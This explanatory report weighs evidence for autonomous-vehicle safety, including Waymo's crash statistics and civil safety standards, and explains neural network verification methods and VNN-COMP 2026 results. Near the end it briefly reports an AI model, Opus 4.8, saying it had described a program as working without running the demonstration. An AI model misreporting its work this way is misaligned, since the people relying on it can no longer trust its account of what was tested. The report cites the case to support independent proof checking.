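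Developers usually know something about a vehicle before road tests begin, and they can use Bayes' theorem to combine that knowledge with the test results. Suppose that, after track tests, simulation and design reviews, an engineer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a car causes one death per billion miles and a 10 percent chance that it causes one per 10 million. The chance of driving 30 million miles without a death is 97 percent at the lower rate and only 5 percent at the higher one. After such a run, the engineer should lower the probability of the higher rate from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, using a tenth of the mileage that the 3/n rule requires.

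The engineer needs fewer test miles because of what they believed at the start. A sceptic who began with a 50 percent belief that the car was unsafe would still hold that belief at about 5 percent after the test. Both also ignore the possibilities in between, such as a car that causes one death per 50 million miles, twice the human rate. That car has a better than even chance of completing 30 million miles without a death, so the road test is only weak evidence against it, and the earlier evidence would have to rule it out. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot projects to supplement road miles, but concluded that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

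### Waymo's record

Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016. By the end of June 2026, the project, now Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million around San Francisco, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes that were the other party's fault.

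| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Even in the top row, with only three Waymo crashes, the data are consistent with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 percent. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with an expected 169. This improvement is smaller and depends partly on whether the driver behind is paying attention.

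Waymo has a conflict of interest in assessing its own safety, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. To deal with under-reporting, they read the description of each incident and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

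Both analyses show a reduction in San Francisco, but they differ on its size. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, measured against a human rate of 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27, which Waymo's correction for unreported injuries would raise to about 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the two studies' human rates within a few percent of each other, so it is not the cause of the gap. Geography is the likelier explanation, because Waymo's figure is weighted towards the dense streets its taxis use, while the IIHS figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland. Against the lower rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64 percent. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer comparison, but the exact percentage depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

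The comparison also favours the cars in other ways. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty, so it had no occupants who could be injured. However, airbags also deploy in empty cars, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it without matching a sober, attentive driver. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo also pools the miles from every software release since the service began, because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. The version now on the road therefore drove only some of the miles in a record that covers several years.

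Whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths is still unsettled, as the company acknowledges. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes during the period in which Waymo drove 271 million miles, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a third outside that period, in Dallas in August. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads, or about six over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6 percent of the time. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

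Raw crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mostly because it had many more cars there. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped.

### Why few other systems could build such a record

Waymo started small in Phoenix, where its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. It repeated this pattern in San Francisco and then in Los Angeles. In each new city, human drivers first map the streets and specialists then supervise the tests, according to El Español. Slow growth limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt and keeps the conditions of use close to those already tested, but it also limits the conclusions that the results can support. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance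 (Quartz, 2026), and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future cities or other companies. In their data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin, its newest city at the time, was 3 percent above the human rate. The sample was too small to mean much, and Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but nobody could have predicted Austin's results from the Phoenix miles.

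The record also depends on Waymo's willingness to publish its mileage. American companies have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash.

Moreover, other drivers in ordinary traffic may be careless or drunk, but hardly any have studied the car in order to make it crash, so last year's traffic is a fair guide to next year's. An enemy would seek out the machine's weak points, and an average over 271 million miles of ordinary traffic would then reflect conditions that no longer apply. Armed forces also have no peacetime source of 50 million realistic combat miles a quarter.

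All of this evidence became available after the cars were already carrying passengers, so it could not have justified the first driverless trip in 2020. People can be hurt before such evidence exists, as happened in two other American programmes that have since shut down. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

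### What civil standards accept instead

Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective validation, separate from its reasons for releasing a car. It decides whether to release each new version using a safety case, in which it divides up the hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each and collects evidence that the version meets them. The aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard that is less demanding than proof and is not defined by a failure rate.

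A hypothetical safety case for a driverless taxi might begin with the claim that it is acceptably safe on mapped streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour, without snow. One hazard is a child who runs out between parked cars. The makers might claim that the taxi brakes as soon as an alert human driver would, and support this with track tests using dummies, thousands of simulated variations and the record of near misses on the road. Each piece of evidence rests on assumptions, such as a clean camera lens, so the safety case must also describe how the taxi detects dirt and what it does then. If the operator wants to run the taxi in snow, the makers have to extend the argument and find new evidence.

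The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a coding error. Most errors of a perception network involve no malfunction, so they fall under another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers then reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. Even when a fleet has driven too few miles to measure its death rate, developers can use the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on how often it will meet new kinds of hazard. If the fleet drives three million miles without meeting a new kind, it should meet fewer than one per million miles in similar driving.

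ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the argument to the learned components, including their data and training. UL 4600 covers an autonomous product as a whole and is built around the safety case. None of these standards sets a required number of failure-free miles. Developers choose their own criteria and must justify them to a reviewer, who decides whether the justification is good enough.

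This flexibility is the standards' main practical strength, since it allows simulation, track tests and road miles to support one another, and it is also their weak point. Nobody can calculate whether a case is complete. Ghalan and colleagues observe that the standards assume developers can list the ways a component might fail, and that the end-to-end networks that drive best are the ones for which such a list is hardest to write. In practice, they say, developers test, patch what went wrong and assemble the results into a safety case, which leaves a finite set of tests standing in for an unlimited range of conditions. (They propose to fill some of the gaps with mathematical proofs about conditions that nobody has driven.)

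Aviation has no finished standard for learned components. EASA's guidance describes what the agency would look for, but manufacturers and regulators want an agreed industry process like the one DO-178C provides for conventional software. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to develop one. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) reviews the gaps in existing standards, and in December 2024 the committee published a taxonomy.

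The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The consultation draft is, by its title, a process standard. Like DO-178C, it would have manufacturers show how they developed a component, since no one can fly three billion hours to measure the result. Decades of airline service suggest that the DO-178C process works, but a new process for learned components would start without that evidence.

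## What can be proved about a neural network?

A road or simulator test covers one input at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover a whole set of inputs. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs about neural networks. They can answer some questions about a network with 138 million weights but fail to answer others about a network with 76,000.

### Stating the problem

A verification question consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as:

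for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a cyclist by at most 8/255 in each pixel value, and ψ might be the condition that "cyclist" gets the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. For a network that advises a pilot, X might be a range of speeds, distances and angles.

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the property. If a verifier finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time or memory and return no answer.

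Nobody can write "all pictures of cyclists" as a formula, so most proofs about image networks concern small changes to particular pictures. These proofs do not show whether the properties they establish matter for the safety of the machine.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

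Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each term lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. Both terms could reach 2 together only if x₂ were 1 in one and −1 in the other, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that x₂ is the same in both.

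A linear envelope keeps that information. For a between −2 and 2, ReLU(a) is never above the straight line (a + 2)/2, which touches it at both ends. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and ReLU, which is widest at a = 0, where the line gives 1 and ReLU gives 0.

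A method called CROWN extends this idea to deep networks. If the input a of a unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, CROWN uses two lines:

λa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN works backward from the output, substituting these lines at each layer until the bound depends only on the original inputs. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each unit to make the final bound as tight as it can. Methods that carry bounds through a network, including interval arithmetic, are called bound propagation methods.

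The advantage over plain intervals grows with the depth of the network. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the inner layers, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

A verifier can find the exact maximum in the small example by splitting the problem into cases, according to which units are on and which are off. A unit that is on passes its input through unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero. In each case, y is a linear function of the network's inputs.

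| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y equals | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the requirement holds.

Branch and bound combines case-splitting with the envelope and often needs fewer cases than splitting alone. Suppose the verifier first splits the first unit. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first term is zero, and the envelope for the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This is below 2.5, so this case needs no further splitting. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the same envelope gives a bound of 3, which is too high, so the verifier splits the second unit as well. Both resulting cases give a bound of 2, which proves the requirement with three cases instead of four. Researchers call a verifier complete if, given unlimited time, it always reaches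 an answer. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, unlike bound propagation alone.

### Why exact checking is hard

Each unit that may be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check. Branch and bound usually avoids nearly all of them, but there is good reason to think no method always can.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right hint. Here the hint is a list of which units are on and which are off. Once those are fixed, the network is a set of linear formulas, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample that matches the list if there is one. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one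 of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "or", since it is 0 when all three inputs are 0 and 1 when any of them is 1. The formula 1 − x computes "not", and the sum of the results shows whether every condition in the puzzle holds. A few more units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

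Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original argument. One step had a computer guess a counterexample and check it, but nobody had shown that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They also proved that the problem remains NP-complete if the network has only one hidden layer and one output, or if its weights and biases can take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). If the number of ReLU units is capped, however, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that a practically useful class of networks that are always easy to check is unlikely to exist.

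These results concern the worst case. A particular network with a particular set of inputs may be much easier.

### Collision-avoidance networks, then and now

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small neural networks can replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes in the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading and both speeds, and it scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work simulated 1.5 million encounters, but the networks also respond to inputs that those simulations did not cover.

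*Reluplex* defined ten properties for these networks. Some required that the network give no unnecessary turning advice, and others that it not advise a strong turn while the aircraft would stay vertically separated for a long time. None of four existing general-purpose logic solvers settled more than two of eight simple test queries within a four-hour limit. Reluplex split a unit only after several failed attempts to settle it by other means. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often fixed the rest. Even so, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

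The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition still uses the same properties. It checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Each of the three finished most checks in less than five seconds and took between 13 and 18 seconds on one of the hardest.

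Some of this progress comes from graphics processors, and developers have had years to tune their tools on these questions. Still, questions that once took days to answer now take seconds on the same networks. The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs because they show engineers exactly which speeds and angles make a network break a rule.

### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers. Thirteen entered the 2026 competition, and the organisers ran all of them on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 checks in total. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The best verifier on each set scored 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

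| Verifier | Score | Checks settled | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, also came first in 2025. It combines the bounds described above with branch and bound, and it processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

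Anthropic's AI programming agent, Claude Code, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, to produce the tool in two months. Vibecheck settled 92 percent of the checks, against 94 percent for the winner, and beat several tools that specialists had developed over many years. Bak is also a specialist and a co-author of the competition report, so the result shows more about what an expert can do with an AI programmer than about what a novice could do. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though its developers think its branch-and-bound method may be new.

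### Why size alone is not the limit

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. The 18 checks on it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

Two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were much harder to verify. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Each of the 200 checks asked whether changing each value in a picture by at most 1/255 could alter the network's answer. α,β-CROWN proved that it could not in 123 checks, and Vibecheck did so in 111.

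The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the designers had removed the transformer checks that a basic method could prove. But other results show that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems included networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and five verifiers settled every check.

In the small example, if x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are always positive. Both units are then on for every allowed input, so y is exactly 2x₁ and there are no cases to split. A million more units that stayed on would make the sums longer but add no cases. The number of cases grows with the number of units that remain undecided over the set X, which depends on the size of X as well as on the network.

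A tool called Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. In a set of 120 checks on both rewritten and original networks, PyRAT settled only 94, while the two strongest verifiers settled all of them.

The type of unit also affects how hard a network is to verify. Splitting a ReLU unit into its on and off cases leaves a straight line in each, so no approximation error remains. Transformers contain curved functions and multiply computed values together, so some error remains after each split and the verifier may have to split again. Another set of problems used traffic-sign classifiers that round many of their internal values to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 checks, which showed that the networks failed them, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

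Larger networks still take more memory to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. By splitting the weights between two graphics processors, they cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks and got exactly the same bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each unit took up more memory than the weights, and their method does not split the slopes between processors.

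### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Adversarial training, described earlier, lowers the loss on the worst altered picture that an attack finds. Certified training lowers the highest loss that the interval bounds allow, which pushes the network towards weights that keep those bounds narrow. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with a mixture of the two. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network.

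| Pictures and largest change per value | Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Certified accuracy | Checks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
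| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

A developer who requires proof at the 8/255 limit currently has to accept a network that misclassifies more than four in ten ordinary pictures. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's study averaged 87.5 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 53.4 percent under attack at the same limit, but those are different and often larger models, and their accuracy under attack was not proved.

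Because some checks timed out, it is also unclear from these results which network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it also has more than twice as many unanswered checks. If every unanswered check turned out to be provable, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6 percent and the standard network's 72.6 percent. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ended without an answer, after the equivalent of about 35 days of computing on one machine.

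### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, but bugs in its software can make it unsound. The competition's organisers can penalise a false proof only if they know the right answer or another verifier finds a counterexample, so some errors probably go unnoticed.

ACT, a verifier that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, while the winner reported proofs for 123. This could be a real advance or a bug. The designers had already removed every check for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that answered "proved" to every check would have received the same score as ACT. On other problems, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers.

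SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near those that gave the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This is not a proof, and its developer describes the answers as unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 115 "verified" checks on ACAS Xu because the properties happened to be true.

For some problem sets, the designers know the answers in advance. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles converted into networks using the construction from the hardness proof. Another contains counterexamples placed where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. On this second set, α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

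The totals mix harmless errors with dangerous ones. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Running the network immediately reveals a bad counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong.

A correct proof about a network can also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer, because verifiers usually model its arithmetic with exact real numbers, while computers round. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same layer's terms in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs. If the proof shows only that one score exceeds another by a tiny margin, rounding may reverse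 their order.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. *Reluplex* measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when it passed one millionth, but stated that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT accounts for rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor. The 2026 competition tightened its rules, so a counterexample must now lie exactly inside X. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it earns points but cannot overturn another verifier's proof. For a deployed system, engineers who have a bound on the rounding error can leave a margin, for instance by proving that y stays below 2.4 when the limit is 2.5.

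A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the small network, the proof would consist of the three cases from branch and bound, with a line of algebra for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and then redo the algebra with exact fractions. The check would not depend on how the verifier chose its cases, so a bug in the verifier could waste time but could not make a false property pass. However, the proofs can be very long, since a hard verification problem may need a very large number of cases. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require them.

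### Language models

Nobody in the competition tried to prove anything about a whole large language model. The closest problems concern small networks that classify sentences. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers made many rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 checks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

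Even the 418 proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

Other attempts analyse more of the model itself. ZonoGPT, a method the NeuralSAT team published in September 2026, aims to bound large GPT models. But the transformers in the competition were already difficult to verify at 76,000 weights, and language models have billions. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, also face a theoretical limit. Bollig covers a proof that no algorithm can decide every verification question of this kind about them, however long it runs. A specification for a language model is also harder to write than one for an aircraft, because "never gives dangerous advice" is no easier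 to express as a formula than "recognises a pedestrian".

### What AI-assisted proving may change

Vibecheck shows that AI can speed up the writing of verifiers. AI could also suggest better ways to split cases, find tighter bounds for curved functions, and write machine-checkable proofs that a verifier is sound. Formal verification has required a lot of expert labour, and AI can now do a good deal of it.

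However, AI-written verifiers make independent checking more important. Slides from a University of Tartu talk, published by the Estonian and Czech cybersecurity project CHESS (2026), reproduce an exchange in which Opus 4.8 wrote that it had described a program as working without running the demonstration. The speaker recommends an approach from the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in which AI proposes code and proofs and formal verification determines whether they are correct. A small proof checker suits this approach because it checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it.

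Even an AI mathematician could not prove the 47 ACAS Xu properties or the 36 traffic-sign properties that have counterexamples, because those properties are false. Developers would have to change the networks or weaken the properties. There may also be true properties that no prover can establish in a reasonable time. A counterexample is short because it is a single input, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Most complexity theorists believe that some of these proofs cannot be shortened by any method. It is unknown whether the networks that engineers care about have properties that need such long proofs, but the progress on ACAS Xu is a reason for some optimism.

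In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by having powerful AI systems write conventional programs that others can verify, instead of controlling machines themselves. Tegmark argues that if a researcher found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the method as code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls.

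This approach is promising for tasks with a clear specification. ACAS Xu is an example, since its networks replace a table that engineers had computed by other means. The approach helps much less with recognising pedestrians, because that task would still lack a clear specification.

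## Does a proof about the network show that the machine is safe?

Engineers can state the ACAS Xu properties exactly because each input to those networks is a meaningful quantity, such as a distance or an angle. One property concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The inputs from a camera are pixels, and no single pixel indicates whether a pedestrian is present. The lack of a definition of a pedestrian already made requirements hard to write. It also creates the specification gap, because a verifier has no formula for the images that contain a pedestrian.

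### What verifiers prove instead

The usual substitute is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) and *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) both attribute its popularity to the specification gap, because researchers can define local robustness without saying what a picture shows.

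The next cyclist a car meets will not be a near copy of any photograph in the test set, and widening the region around each photograph does not help. Suppose that in a picture of a road, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the asphalt is at 0.4 and the lane line at 0.7. At night they fall to 0.05 and 0.3, so the region must let pixels change by 0.4 to contain the night picture. But because each pixel can change independently, the region also contains a daytime picture in which the lane line has vanished, because its pixels fell to 0.4, and a new line has appeared a metre to the left, where asphalt pixels rose to 0.7. A good network should steer differently there, so no good network can satisfy the property "the steering stays the same" across the whole region. The region also contains speckle patterns that no camera could form. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that a bound over such a region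 gives no information about real disturbances.

### A proof about fog, night and low sun

In their study of September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues replaced the pixel range with a single number. They had the CARLA simulator draw each view of the road twice from exactly the same position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two pictures:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

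The picture is clear at s = 0 and shows the full disturbance at s = 1. The verifier has to consider every value of s, but s is only one unknown, whereas letting each pixel vary within its own range creates thousands.

The simulated car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on a highway loop, in both directions, and on a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. A network controlled only the steering, using images from one camera. To keep the networks small enough to verify, the researchers used distillation, training a larger "teacher" network to drive and then training smaller ones to imitate it. Each road had a clear-trained network, which learned only from clear conditions, and a mixed-trained network, which learned from all four conditions. These networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

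The safety limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the steering is off by a small constant angle Δδ, a car with speed v and wheelbase L turns away from its lane at a rate of vΔδ/L. After t seconds its heading is wrong by vΔδt/L, so it drifts sideways at v²Δδt/L. Over T seconds the drift adds up to

y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

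The researchers set T, the time an error lasts, to 1.85 seconds. With v = 8.94 metres per second and L = 3.005 metres, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the car's 0.668-metre margin.

CROWN, the method of linear envelopes described earlier, then bounded how far the disturbance could move the network's steering from its output in clear conditions. The researchers computed this bound at points all along the route, letting s differ from point to point, and compared the average with the tolerance. The arterial road had 133 points, so testing every combination of ten strengths per point would take 10¹³³ drives, while the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

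The table compares the proofs with three simulated laps in each condition at full strength. Each distance is the furthest the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

| Network and condition | Highway, driving | Highway, proof | Arterial, driving | Arterial, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | stayed in lane (0.40 m) | certified | left lane | not certified |
| Clear-trained, night | left lane | not certified | left lane | not certified |
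| Clear-trained, low sun | left lane | not certified | left lane | not certified |
| Mixed-trained, fog | stayed in lane (0.11 m) | certified | stayed in lane (0.59 m) | not certified |
| Mixed-trained, night | stayed in lane (0.26 m) | certified | stayed in lane (0.30 m) | not certified |
| Mixed-trained, low sun | stayed in lane (0.16 m) | certified | stayed in lane (0.67 m) | certified |

The proofs matched the driving in all six highway cases, partly because the researchers chose the value of T from the steering error at which cars began to leave their lane on the highway. They report that the highway verdicts would stay the same for values of T spanning a factor of 1.7. The arterial road is the fairer test because they reused T without adjusting it. The proofs matched the driving in four of the six cases there.

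In the other two cases, fog and night, the mixed-trained network drove cleanly but did not receive a certificate. Some sequences of strengths that changed from point to point did push the average error past the tolerance, to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so the failure was not due to a loose bound. No single strength applied to the whole road did so. Real fog is patchy, so it is reasonable to ask the stricter question, which lets the strength vary. But fog is very unlikely to thicken and thin at 133 points so as always to push the car the same way.

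The study's main argument for checking a whole range of strengths comes from the clear-trained network on the arterial road. At full strength, the network's average error was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified it in both conditions. But the error exceeded the tolerance at intermediate strengths, peaking at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60).

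Ghalan and colleagues say that these peaks explain why the car left its lane on every lap. That doesn't follow, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. Nobody has yet tested the car at the intermediate strengths. A more likely explanation is that the error was averaged over the lap, so errors to the left on one stretch and to the right on another cancelled out, though either could take the car out of its lane. The researchers first tried using the worst single image instead, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly.

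The averaging also weakens the certificates, since a small average error doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. Using clear-weather steering as the reference weakens them too. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network already strayed 0.40 metres in clear weather, yet the tolerance still allows the full 0.668 metres for the disturbance. In low sun, the only disturbance certified there, the car used up its whole margin. The study also lists four clear-weather certificates, but these are vacuous because they compare the network's steering with itself, so the difference is zero whatever the network does.

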